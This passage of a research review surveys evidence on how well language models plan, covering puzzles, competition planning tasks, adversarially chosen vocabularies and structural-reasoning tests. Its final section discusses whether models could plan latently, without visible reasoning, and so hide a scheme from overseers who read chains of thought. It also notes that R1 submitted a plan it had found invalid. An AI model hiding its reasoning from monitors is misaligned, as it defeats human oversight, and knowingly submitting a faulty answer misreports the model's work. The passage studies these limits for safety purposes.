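Apple's group had tried to rule out a related explanation, that randomness in the models' word choice causes the errors. When they switched off this randomness in R1, the model collapsed at eight disks instead of nine. This shows that random word choice isn't the main cause, but it doesn't count against Raju and Netrapalli's theory, in which the noise arises inside the model's computation.

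Both sides agree that models fail even when they have the method, but they disagree about whether this is a failure of reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues think it is, because they see a weakness in following logical steps. Sinha's group and Raju and Netrapalli consider it a failure of execution that is little evidence about reasoning. The distinction doesn't affect whether a plan is valid, since one illegal move ruins it either way. It matters a lot for predicting progress, because a model that slips occasionally needs only better accuracy or a way of catching its errors, while one with no workable method needs a new ability.

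### A million moves, and newer models

Error-catching turned out to work extremely well on the Tower of Hanoi. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved it with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small chat model. Each call to the model covered a single move:

1. The model gets the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and writes the next move and the resulting position.
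2. The system throws away any answer that is too long or wrongly formatted, since such answers are more often wrong.
3. It keeps asking until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
4. It makes that move and passes the new position to the next call.

If the model is right with probability p, its wrong answers all agree, and voting continues until one answer leads by k votes, the right answer wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ). At 99.9% accuracy and a required lead of three, voting selects a wrong move about once in a billion moves. The chance of any error in a million moves is then about 0.1%, while without voting an error would be practically certain.

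This isn't evidence that GPT-4.1 mini can plan, since the researchers supplied the strategy and divided up the work. Dividing up the work wasn't enough by itself, either. When Su's group had chat models play one move at a time, without a strategy or voting, they failed at smaller sizes than when they wrote the whole solution at once, and often went round in circles. (The group ran each test only once.)

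Voting also depends on errors being scattered. Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found in *LEAD* that this holds for the Tower of Hanoi but not for checker jumping. There, o4-mini got most moves right, but it got a few wrong more than half the time, usually because it dropped a checker from a long row of identical ones. Taking more votes on those moves only reinforces the error. With 13 checkers on each side, voting never produced a full solution. Having the model write out several moves ahead, and combining overlapping predictions, raised the success rate to 76%. With the same method, GPT-5.2 solved 80% of puzzles with 17 checkers on each side, which take 323 moves. Apple had reported collapses at four checkers on each side in models without this help.

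Newer models have also improved without help. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, both from late 2025, passed the fourth difficulty level of a Hanoi test. On a puzzle about measuring water with jugs, only Gemini 3 Pro passed the fourth level, and no model passed the fifth.

### Which findings survived

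The collapse in accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi held up, at least for models from early 2025 that had to write out every move, but Apple's result for river crossings with six or more pairs did not. The finding that models did not benefit from being given an algorithm also held up on the Tower of Hanoi, though it now looks more like evidence that they execute steps unreliably than that they lack insight.

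The drop in effort is real too, though it probably doesn't cause the failures. Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote less per request once the Hanoi puzzles became too hard. But when Dellibarda Varela's group had two copies of the model work together, the copies kept writing at length and did even worse. The finding that thinking doesn't help on the easiest puzzles is less certain, because Su's group found that thinking models consistently did better.

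The suggestion of a fundamental barrier has held up least well. The puzzle size at which models collapse differs between them and has changed as they improved, as we would expect if the failures came from accumulated errors. Corrêa and colleagues later found that the best models could write valid plans of hundreds of steps without an outside checker to correct them.

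## Competition-level planning tasks, 2025 and 2026

By 2026 some models solved nearly every PlanBench problem, so researchers tested them on harder tasks from the International Planning Competition. The competition has run since 1998, according to Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues in *Planner Museum*.

### How far models had saturated PlanBench

In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% on PlanBench, but GPT-5.4, a 2026 model from OpenAI, working alone solved only 33.3% of the Mystery Blocksworld problems and 7.3% of a set of Logistics problems with deceptive names. The researchers also had GPT-5.4 write each problem in PDDL, correct its errors over up to four rounds, and leave the search to a planner. That system solved every problem in both sets, so GPT-5.4 could evidently read the disguised rules but often failed when it had to find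 the plan itself.

*Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) also reports uneven scores on 600 Mystery Blocksworld problems that models attempted without a planner. Claude 4.6 solved 60.5% and GPT-5.2 only 6.2%. The older GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 solved none.

The low OpenAI scores probably reflect how the researchers ran the models. GPT-5 mini, which is older and smaller than GPT-5.4, averaged 76.6% across the four PlanBench sets in the first study. OpenAI lets developers choose how much its recent models reason before answering, and a model that reasons little or not at all would behave like a chat model. Grading errors are too small to explain the gap. The first study used a language model to grade answers, and when it graded the same GPT-5.4 answers repeatedly, the scores differed by at most 10 points on the PlanBench sets.

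PlanBench was therefore close to saturated for the best models by 2026, but a new model's name didn't guarantee a good score.

### 360 new tasks

Corrêa and colleagues first published their study in November 2025 and updated it in May 2026 with newer Gemini models. They took eight domains from the 2023 competition and generated 45 new tasks for each, with the same range of sizes as the competition's tasks. The Blocksworld tasks have between 5 and 477 blocks.

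Each model got the domain and the task in PDDL, two worked examples from other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and could not run code or call a planner. VAL checked every plan. The planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. Besides LAMA, they included DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which had won two tracks of the 2023 competition. The obfuscated version replaced every name with a random string.

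| Solver | Release | Standard tasks (of 360) | Obfuscated tasks (of 360) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Jan 2024 version | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Apr 2025 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2025 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Late 2025 | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Early 2026 | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | – | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | 2023 | 227 | 227 |
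| Scorpion Maidu | 2023 | 234 | 234 |

GPT-5 solved ten times as many standard tasks as GPT-4.1, which came out less than four months earlier. Corrêa and colleagues think the improvement is likely due to GPT-5's training for reasoning.

The word "rival" in the paper's title is about right, because Gemini 3.1 Pro leads Scorpion Maidu by only 11 tasks, a difference that chance could easily produce. The lead also depends on the choice of domains, since Gemini would trail by 156 to 181 without Childsnack and Spanner. Choosing the best of the three planners for each domain would solve 253 tasks, more than Gemini solved.

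These are results for models up to early 2026. Later models may well do better.

### Where models beat planners, and where they don't

The totals hide very large differences between domains. The planner column in this table gives the best result by any of the three planners.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | What the solver must do | Best planner | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
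| Blocksworld | Rebuild stacks of blocks | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches | 31 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | Paint a floor in a pattern | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic | Take lift passengers to their floors | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | Collect and transmit data on a planet | 34 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes to marked places | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts | 38 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
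| Transport | Deliver packages by road | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |

In Spanner, someone who can only walk towards a gate picks up spanners along the way and must then tighten the nuts there. Each spanner works only once, so a person sees at once that the walker should pick up every spanner. The usual estimates assume that actions never make anything false, so they treat one spanner as enough for all the nuts. LAMA, which relies heavily on these estimates, solved only 15 of the 45 tasks, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all of them.

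Childsnack has a similar trap. Some children are allergic to gluten, and a solver that uses up the gluten-free ingredients on the others can't finish. It can avoid this by making the allergic children's sandwiches first. Corrêa and colleagues observe that models are especially good at domains where the plan repeats the same pattern of actions, and both of these domains fit that description.

Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on nine tasks in Miconic, even though the domain has a simple solution in which a lift fetches and delivers the passengers one at a time. All three planners solved every task. The largest tasks have 470 passengers and need well over a thousand actions, so the model probably made mistakes keeping track of the plan rather than failing to find a method.

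Rovers is the models' worst domain relative to the planners. Several vehicles travel between waypoints, take soil and rock samples and photographs, and transmit the results. Each vehicle has its own equipment and usable routes, so a solver has to combine many facts scattered through a long task description. LAMA solved 34 of these tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16.

Of the eight domains, Sokoban is the closest to a pure test of search. The player can push a box but not pull it, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one bad push can make the task unsolvable long before the problem becomes apparent. No general rule prevents this. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15, 14 and 15 tasks, so newer models hardly improved. In Floortile, by contrast, the score rose from 4 with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 26 with Gemini 3 Pro. Sokoban was also hard for the planners, but Scorpion Maidu solved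 22 tasks.

The pattern suggests that models gained most where they could work out a good method and follow it, and least where they had to compare many alternatives. But there are only eight domains, and a domain can be hard for several reasons at once.

### Long plans that need few decisions

Some of the models' valid plans run to more than 200 steps. The longest, by GPT-5 in Miconic, has 1,729. A model would need to get each action right about 99.96% of the time to have an even chance of writing a plan that long without an error. One success might be partly luck, but the plan is far longer than the 255 moves needed for Apple's eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had almost always failed.

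Plan length is a poor measure of how much reasoning a plan required. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro tends to unstack everything first, even if part of a stack is already correct, which makes the plan longer but easier to work out.

In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) found further evidence that models follow a procedure. They gave Gemini 3 Pro several kinds of large Blocksworld task and counted its reasoning tokens. When it succeeded, it used about 47 tokens for each step of the shortest plan, whatever the kind of task. A search through many arrangements would have used more tokens per step as the tasks grew. We would expect a constant number per step from a model that traces which blocks are in the way and moves them one by one. Its failures tended to come at high token counts, which suggests that it ran out of tokens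 or lost track.

### Did the models remember the answers?

The 360 tasks were new, so no model could have memorised their solutions, but a model might have learned a method for each of the old domains from textbooks, code and earlier competitions. Obfuscating the domains doesn't rule this out, because Gemini 3.1 Pro still identified some of them.

Besides Blocksworld, the model consistently identified Floortile, Sokoban and Transport in its written reasoning. For instance, it recognised Sokoban from rules about pushing things around a grid. It never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

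If Gemini had depended on recognising the domain, its score should have fallen much further on the four it didn't recognise. It fell by the same amount in both groups:

| | Four domains Gemini recognised (180 tasks) | Four it did not recognise (180 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 50 → 12 | 107 → 81 |
| GPT-5 | 73 → 43 | 132 → 109 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 104 → 97 | 141 → 134 |

On the unrecognised domains, with random names throughout, Gemini solved 134 tasks, compared with 129 for Scorpion Maidu and 142 for DecStar. This is good evidence that Gemini can plan from the stated rules, but it isn't conclusive, because a model may benefit from familiarity with a domain without mentioning it in its reasoning.

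In the other two rows, however, R1 and GPT-5 lost a much larger share of their tasks in the domains that Gemini recognised. These include some of the best-known domains in planning, so the ordinary names may have reminded the models of useful methods. Gemini may have lost less there because it identified the domains. If it had lost the same share of those tasks as GPT-5, its obfuscated total would have been about 195 instead of 231. That is still well above GPT-5's 152, so recognition could explain at most part of Gemini's advantage.

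Bohnet and colleagues disguised Blocksworld more thoroughly, rewriting it as a puzzle about detaching and attaching the nodes of a graph, with no mention of blocks, stacks or a hand. Gemini 3 Pro could still solve large tasks that involved building one tower from many blocks. It began to fail at around 90 goal blocks and failed consistently after 150. It did somewhat better with ordinary Blocksworld, so the familiar description still helped.

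### Names chosen to mislead

Words that mislead a model could cause more mistakes than random strings, which are merely meaningless. A November 2026 study searched for such words systematically.

Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a small language model to invent misleading vocabularies. Their method works like this:

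1. The attacking model proposes several complete sets of names for the actions, facts and objects in a domain.
2. A program puts each set into a planning problem and leaves the rest of the text alone.
3. A reasoning-trained model, DeepSeek V3.2, tries to solve the problem.
4. The attacker earns a reward if the plan fails, a small bonus for names far in meaning from the originals, and a penalty for duplicate or missing names.
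5. Reinforcement learning makes the more successful kinds of vocabulary more likely.

A symbolic solver confirmed that every disguised problem still had a solution. The researchers then tried the vocabularies on four other reasoning-trained models, all from 2025. The tasks were small Blocksworld problems from PlanBench, an even simpler task of walking to an object in a grid, and "Unlock", in which an agent in a grid fetches a key and opens a door. These are success rates on the first try:

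| Model | Blocksworld, ordinary names | Random words | Attacker's names | Unlock, ordinary names | Random words | Attacker's names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025 version) | 89% | 56% | 33% | 83% | 73% | 14% |
| o4-mini | 92% | 44% | 40% | 93% | 57% | 16% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 91% | 28% | 22% | 59% | 47% | 26% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93% | 21% | 12% | 83% | 80% | 55% |

On Blocksworld, random English words caused most of the drop in performance, and the trained attacker lowered o4-mini's performance almost no further. The attacker had a much larger effect on Unlock, where R1 had performed well with random words. Models from 2025 could therefore appear robust to one way of disguising a problem but fail badly on another.

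In one Blocksworld problem, the attacker's vocabulary used "suddenlyfurnacesundermine" to mean that one block is on another and "molecularslaughteredhypnotic" to mean that a block is clear. R1 found that the first action of its plan was impossible but decided to submit the plan anyway. Many names in this vocabulary share fragments, such as "hypnotic" and "majestically", so part of the difficulty may be telling them apart. Length alone doesn't seem to be the cause, because on the walking task the vocabularies that made R1 fail had shorter names on average than those that didn't.

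Obadinma and Zhu also asked the models to guess what each name meant, rewrote the problems with the guesses, and had the models solve them again. On the walking task, o4-mini's success rate rose from 60% to 98%, nearly its score with the original names. On Blocksworld, its rate rose from 40% to 64% and R1's rose from 33% to 55%, so each model recovered a little under half of what it had lost. By the researchers' measure, only about half of the guessed names on Blocksworld matched the originals in meaning, compared with 82% on the walking task.

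Obadinma and Zhu conclude that the models understand a disguised domain better than they can plan in it. The walking task supports this well, but the partial recovery on Blocksworld could equally mean that the models understood only part of the domain. Splitting the work into two requests also gave the models more computation, which may explain some of the gain.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did something similar without being prompted to when it identified a disguised problem as Sokoban. Nobody has reported how it performs with the attacker's names, so its small loss with random strings doesn't prove that misleading names wouldn't affect it more.

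Some chat models can still solve some problems without familiar names. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gradually replaced the names of actions and facts in 40 short Blocksworld problems with meaningless ones. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older chat model, solved 67.5% of the problems with the ordinary names and 40% when all the names were meaningless. The problems were easy (none needed more than 12 actions), and the prompt told the model to reason through each change of state. A score near zero on Mystery Blocksworld thus depended on the length of the problems and the form of the prompt as well as on the names.

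### What planners still do better

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan. They write that classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the plan must be as short as possible.

Bohnet's group seems at first to contradict this. They built Blocksworld tasks for which a formula gives the length of the shortest plan. If T is the set of blocks that belong in the goal tower, and depth(b) is the number of blocks on top of block b at the start, the shortest plan takes

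Σ 2·depth(b) + 2(|T| − 1)

actions, where the sum covers every block b in T. Each block in the way takes two actions to move to the table. Each goal block except the lowest takes two more to put in place. In one task with 50 blocks, the goal was to put b3 on b16. Seven blocks covered b3 and three covered b16, so the shortest plan had 2 × 10 + 2 = 22 actions.

Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for some tasks with over 100 goal blocks. LAMA failed or gave longer plans on tasks with more than about 25, and a planner that guarantees shortest plans finished none. But the planners had only 60 seconds, and the tasks left out what makes shortest plans hard to find, which is having to choose which of two goal blocks in the same stack to set aside. No two goal blocks started in the same stack, so clearing them and stacking them in order always gave a shortest plan.

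When the researchers put two goal blocks in each stack, Gemini still solved about 58% of the tasks, but only 10% with a shortest plan. Its valid plans were typically 25 to 35% too long, as its procedure was good but happened to be optimal for only one kind of task. Even on the easier version, Bohnet and colleagues count only 21% of tasks as solved optimally, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that the model tracks the optimum with "near-perfect precision".

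VAL can't confirm that a valid plan is the shortest, so a plan written by a language model carries no such guarantee. *LeanPlan* (2026) gets around this by having the model write a part of the planner that human experts would once have designed. For each domain, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a program that estimates the remaining distance to the goal, along with a computer-checked proof that the estimate is never too high. A standard search that uses such an estimate is certain to return a shortest plan. This method solved 281 of 900 tasks from the 2023 competition, while Scorpion, a leading planner for shortest plans, solved 221. On 270 tasks from three new, previously unpublished domains, it solved 67 and Scorpion solved 51.

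The same approach also needs less computing power. The planners in the study by Corrêa and colleagues ran on a single processor core and typically finished within seconds, whereas R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics-card memory to run. Once a model has written a program for a domain, an ordinary computer can use it to solve any number of tasks in that domain. Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026), in *Planning in the LLM Era*, argue for this use of language models because it is more reliable and more efficient than asking a model for every plan.

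Corrêa's online leaderboard covers this approach on the same eight domains, with a different set of 720 tasks. Each model writes 25 candidate programs for estimating distances, and a simple search program uses the one that does best on training tasks. With GPT-5's programs, the search solved 450 tasks, about the same as the 448 solved by Fast Downward Stone Soup, a combination of several planners. GPT-4.1 had solved only 20 of 360 tasks (6%) as a direct planner, but the search solved 327 of 720 (45%) with its programs. GPT-4.1 evidently had useful information about how to approach these domains but lacked the ability to carry out a plan step by step in its own answer.

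## Whether planning is one ability or several

Coverage can't show whether a model lacked a method or made a mistake while applying it, because a failed plan counts the same either way. A group at IBM therefore built tests with separate questions about each part of planning.

### Eight questions about a planning problem

*ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on seven kinds of question that matter for reliable planning, in yes/no and multiple-choice form. GPT-4o got 78% of the multiple-choice questions right and o1-preview got 87%. But a planner has no short list of options to choose from. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) makes the questions open-ended and adds an eighth kind. On the seven shared kinds, GPT-4o averaged 40% and o1-preview 48%.

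| Question type | What the model has to give |
|---|---|
| Applicability | Every action that is possible now |
| Progression | Every fact that a given action makes true or false |
| Validation | The position of the first impossible action in a faulty plan |
| Justification | A shortened version of a plan that has needless steps |
| Next action | An action that brings the goal closer |
| Reachability | A fact that can never become true |
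| Action reachability | An action that can never become possible |
| Landmarks | A fact that must become true on every route to the goal |

The test has 1,040 questions, ten of each kind in each of 13 domains. In one domain, a ferry carries cars between locations, one car at a time. In one applicability question, the ferry is at one of two locations with a car on board and 19 others on land. The only possible actions are unloading the car and sailing to the other location. The solver can work this out by comparing the rules with the current state.

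In a landmark question from the same domain, a car, c3, must cross the water. Every plan has to put c3 on the ferry, so "c3 is on the ferry" is a landmark. A car already at its destination could also board the ferry, but it doesn't have to, so its being on the ferry is not a landmark. The solver therefore has to consider every plan that reaches the goal, whereas planning only requires finding one.

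To grade a proposed landmark, a program adds a marker fact that holds at the start and that the goal requires. It then makes every action that would achieve the proposed fact also delete the marker. A plan can now succeed only if it never achieves that fact. If a planner proves that no such plan exists, the fact is a landmark.

### Models as test-takers

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, analysed answers to ACPBench Hard with item response theory. This method comes from educational testing and estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the same record of right and wrong answers. The test-takers are open-weight models from Alibaba, Google and IBM, each in up to three settings: answering directly, writing a chain of thought, and keeping notes in a scratchpad. A model counts as a separate test-taker in each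 setting, so the nine models in the original comparison gave 27 test-takers.

The simplest version gives each test-taker one ability, θ, and each question one difficulty, b:

P(correct) = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

A model has a 50% chance of answering correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty, and an 88% chance when its ability is two units higher. Under this formula, a model that beats another on one kind of question should, apart from luck, beat it on every kind. Kokel and colleagues had already found that no model led on all eight kinds.

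The version that Huang and colleagues prefer has two abilities and two difficulties:

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Because the two parts are multiplied, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. Their estimated average difficulties are b₁ = 0.31 and b₂ = −0.85 for progression, and b₁ = −1.57 and b₂ = 0.50 for reachability. These are the formula's predictions for three imaginary models:

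| Abilities | Progression | Reachability |
|---|---|---|
| θ₁ = 2, θ₂ = 0 | 0.84 × 0.70 = 59% | 0.97 × 0.38 = 37% |
| θ₁ = 4, θ₂ = 0 | 0.98 × 0.70 = 68% | 1.00 × 0.38 = 38% |
| θ₁ = 2, θ₂ = 2 | 0.84 × 0.95 = 80% | 0.97 × 0.82 = 80% |

Raising θ₁ from 2 to 4 helps with progression but adds only one point on reachability. The reachability score stays at 38% until θ₂ rises, no matter how high θ₁ goes.

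The researchers varied the number of abilities and tried formulas in which one ability can compensate for another. They compared these versions using information criteria, which favour a close fit and penalise extra parameters. They chose the product of two abilities partly because it was easier to interpret, although a version with four better predicted answers held back from the fitting. The comparison is therefore better evidence that planning involves more than one ability than that it involves exactly two. The sample of 27 test-takers is also small by the standards of educational testing, especially since three of them are often the same model.

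### What rises with size and what doesn't

Huang and colleagues call θ₁ "operational reasoning", the ability to follow actions and their effects, and associate it with applicability, progression and validation. They call θ₂ "structural enumeration", the ability to work out what is reachable and what every route must pass through. It matters most for reachability, action reachability and landmarks. A regression over all the models gave very different results for the two:

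| Change | Effect on operational ability | Effect on structural ability |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model, per unit of log size | +4.34 | +0.07 |
| Chain of thought instead of a direct answer | +1.81 | −0.39 |
| Scratchpad instead of a direct answer | +1.97 | −1.19 |

The scratchpad's failure is surprising, because notes should help with a search too big to keep track of in one's head. The model worked inside OpenCode, a program that lets it read and edit files, and had up to 20 minutes per question. It was instructed to keep separate lists of states to explore, states already checked, dead ends and candidate answers. Qwen3.5-27B scored 48% when it answered directly, 54% with the scratchpad and 62% with an ordinary chain of thought. On the quarter of questions with the highest structural difficulty, it scored 1% with the scratchpad and about 5% with a chain of thought. These low scores are partly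 circular, since a question gets a high difficulty rating when models fail it.

The notes can go wrong. In one delivery problem, the model had to name an action that could never become possible, such as unloading the aeroplane at a place with no airport. It named a flight between two airports, which was possible straight away. It had worked out which places were airports from the aeroplane's location instead of from the list in the problem. Its notes included a reminder to check for other airports, but it never did.

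Estimated structural ability stays flat as models get larger, but that estimate depends on the formula, and larger models can still score better on structural questions. With a chain of thought, Qwen3.5-27B answered 57% of the reachability questions correctly, twice the average across models. Under the formula, such gains count as operational ability, and the smallest models have too little of it even for questions that require only a little.

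### What the hidden states contain

A model might have the right information internally and still give a wrong answer. To test this, Huang and colleagues asked Qwen3.5 models whether proposed answers were valid. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to make the same judgement. The probe was right 66% of the time on average, compared with 50% for the models. In 32% of cases the probe was right and the model was wrong, and in 18% both were wrong.

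The probe was right 88% of the time on progression, so the models often failed to use information they had. It was right only about 58% of the time on landmarks and action reachability. Huang and colleagues take the lower accuracy as a sign that the models largely lack the structural ability, which would explain why prompts and scratchpads failed to bring it out.

That reading is reasonable, but a linear probe can miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form. A follow-up test also failed to support it. If the probe's errors show where the model lacks information, supplying that information should help most on questions that both the probe and the model got wrong. Doing so corrected the model's answers to 14% of those questions and 12% of the questions that only the model got wrong, which is no real difference.

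### Search, or the form of the question

Huang and colleagues then did part of the search for the model. A program based on Fast Downward worked out everything that was reachable and listed it in the prompt. In another test, Qwen3.5-27B had to write its own program to do this. In a third, it had to analyse its failures and try again.

| Qwen3.5-27B | Chain of thought | Own search program | Full list supplied | Analyse failures and retry |
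|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | 56.9% | 35.4% | 70.0% | 63.1% |
| Landmarks | 53.8% | 22.3% | 52.3% | 65.4% |
| Action reachability | 6.9% | 7.7% | 10.0% | 7.7% |

On reachability, this fits their explanation that the model can use a list but can't produce one. Irrelevant text of the same length didn't help, and a misleading list lowered the score by 23 points. The model's own programs mostly failed because they described the problem wrongly.

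The other two rows fit much less well. The full list didn't help with landmarks. On action reachability, a model given every reachable action only needs to name one that isn't on the list, yet it still failed 90% of the time, so searching can't be the main obstacle there. Retrying also raised the estimated structural ability by about as much as the list did, which contradicts the paper's claim that only a change in where the enumeration happens can affect that estimate.

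Some of the difficulty may come from what counts as an answer. In one of IBM's ferry questions, every car can go anywhere, and the action listed as impossible is sailing from a place to itself. Many people wouldn't think of that as an action. Of the 16 action-reachability questions that o1-preview got right, nine had the answer "none" and four depended on the fact that a block can't be stacked on itself.

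The two abilities may also partly reflect the difference between checking an answer and producing one. Validation and justification questions, which supply a plan to work on, have the lowest structural difficulty. Applicability questions concern only the present state, so they should need no structural ability, but the model has to produce a complete list. Their estimated structural difficulty (1.06) is higher than that of reachability (0.50) or landmarks (0.64). Huang and colleagues also labelled each question type by whether it calls for checking or for search. They gave every type exactly one of the two labels, so their data can't show whether the second ability tracks checking or search.

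Yes/no versions of the questions raised scores most on the types with the highest structural difficulty. Action reachability, for example, rose from 3% to 63%. The paper presents this as support for its account, but guessing alone gets about half of yes/no questions right, so the types with the lowest open-ended scores were bound to gain the most.

### Scores of larger models

The largest model in this analysis has 27 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues left out proprietary systems such as GPT-5.5 because of the cost and because others would not be able to reproduce the results, and they accept that larger models might behave differently. Kokel and colleagues published scores for larger models, none newer than 2025, which allow a partial check. Each score is based on 130 questions, so differences of less than about ten points could be due to chance.

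| Question type | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | o1-preview | GPT OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability | 12% | 14% | 25% | 44% | 0% |
| Progression | 65% | 74% | 78% | 89% | 79% |
| Validation | 20% | 48% | 62% | 26% | 70% |
| Reachability | 28% | 26% | 32% | 66% | 68% |
| Action reachability | 2% | 4% | 1% | 12% | 13% |
| Landmarks | 20% | 15% | 29% | 56% | 49% |

The results for the two Llama chat models support the finding about size. The larger model did much better on validation and probably somewhat better on progression, but no better on any of the three structural types.

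Results from reasoning-trained models don't support the finding about written reasoning. o1-preview scored 34 points higher than GPT-4o on reachability and 27 points higher on landmarks, compared with 19 on applicability and 11 on progression. If the product formula is right, better operational reasoning can't explain this pattern. To score 78% on progression, GPT-4o would need a θ₁ of at least 1.6, which already puts the operational part of a typical reachability question at about 96%. Perfect operational reasoning would then raise its reachability score from 32% to only about 33%. The formula therefore implies that o1-preview has much more structural ability than GPT-4o. OpenAI may have changed more than the reasoning training between the two models, but GPT OSS 120B, another reasoning-trained model, has similar scores on all three structural types.

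Some of the scores are poor measures of ability. o1-preview's low score on validation looks like a counting problem, since 86% of its wrong answers were off by one position. GPT OSS 120B got every applicability question wrong but could name a useful next action 78% of the time, which would be very odd if it couldn't tell which actions were possible. DeepSeek R1 scored only 24% on reachability and 20% on landmarks, probably because Kokel and colleagues limited most models to 1,000 tokens, far less than R1 normally writes. (They allowed GPT OSS 4,000.)

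Neither study includes GPT-5, which Corrêa and colleagues found competitive with the planner LAMA. That result doesn't show whether GPT-5 has the structural ability, because a model can write a valid plan after finding a single route.

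## Planning without written reasoning, and what it means for scheming

Reasoning-trained models plan much better when they write before they answer. That is good news for anyone worried about scheming, provided the models need the writing. An overseer, whether a person or another program, can read a chain of thought and may notice a plan to deceive. Latent planning takes place in a model's internal activations and leaves no text to read. A model that has to write in order to plan can't hide a long scheme just by leaving it out, but one that writes only out of habit could stop, for instance if its training penalised incriminating thoughts.

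The competition-level results can't show which kind of model GPT-5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro is, because both wrote at length before answering. Two papers from April 2026 tested latent planning directly. Both rely on the fact that a language model can carry out only a limited number of consecutive steps for each token it produces. Each token comes from one *forward pass*, in which the text so far goes through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer can use only the results of earlier layers. Writing gets around this limit because the model reads its own words back in on the next pass.

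### Finding the right branch

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, used a path-finding task on star graphs. A star graph is a network in which several branches of equal length run outwards from a central node. The model gets a list of links, the number of the central node, and the number of a target at the end of one branch. It has to name the first node on the way to the target. With three branches of three nodes each, the list might be:

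9–4, 7–3, 1–8, 2–9, 7–5, 6–0, 5–1, 3–6, 7–2

Suppose the centre is 7 and the target is 8. The centre is linked to 2, 3 and 5. The answer is 5, because 8 is linked to 1, 1 to 5, and 5 to 7.

Nothing near the centre shows which branch is correct. Nodes 2, 3 and 5 each have two links, the branches are equally long, the nodes are numbered at random, and the links are listed in random order. A model that looks only at the neighbours of 7 has to guess, and will be right a third of the time. Blocksworld is a less strict test, since rules of thumb can solve some of its problems.

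Xu and colleagues call this example a three-step problem because the branch has three nodes. Tracing back from 8 to 5 takes only two look-ups, so their step counts are one higher than the number of links a model must follow. They left out two-node branches, where the answer is right next to the target.

The models had to reply with a single number, so they could not reason in writing. Training gave them the correct number for each graph but no intermediate steps, and each model trained on problems of only one length. This makes the task hard to learn, because a partial method does not improve the model's answers. For example, a model that can trace back only two links of a six-step problem still has to guess the first node.

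Guessing is right more often when there are fewer branches, so the researchers converted accuracy into a score they call skill. With k branches,

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. An accuracy of 70% gives a skill of 0.4 with two branches and 0.67 with ten. A model passed at a given length if it beat guessing for at least one number of branches, by a margin that luck would produce no more than once in 100,000 tries.

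| Model | How it learned the task | Longest branch it passed |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny transformer (1.6 million parameters) | Trained from scratch on 100,000 graphs | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Fine-tuned on 10,000 graphs | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | Fine-tuned on 2,000 graphs | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned on 10,000 graphs | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B | Fine-tuned on 2,000 graphs | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Fine-tuned on 100 graphs | 5 |
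| GPT-4o | Three examples in the prompt | 4 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning switched off | No examples | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning switched off | Three examples in the prompt | 7 |

All these language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Giving the tiny one 32 layers instead of 8, or making it wider, didn't get it past three steps. Larger models did much better on graphs with many branches than on graphs with long ones. GPT-4o solved graphs with ten branches of three nodes each (31 nodes in all) but failed on graphs with two branches of six (13 nodes in all).

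Xu and colleagues conclude that scale does little to raise the ceiling, because GPT-5.4 got only one step further than GPT-4o without examples. But with three examples in the prompt, GPT-4o reached four steps and GPT-5.4 reached seven. Fine-tuning took GPT-4o one step further than examples did, but OpenAI didn't offer it for GPT-5.4. Seven is therefore a lower bound for GPT-5.4, as the researchers say, and later models may reach further.

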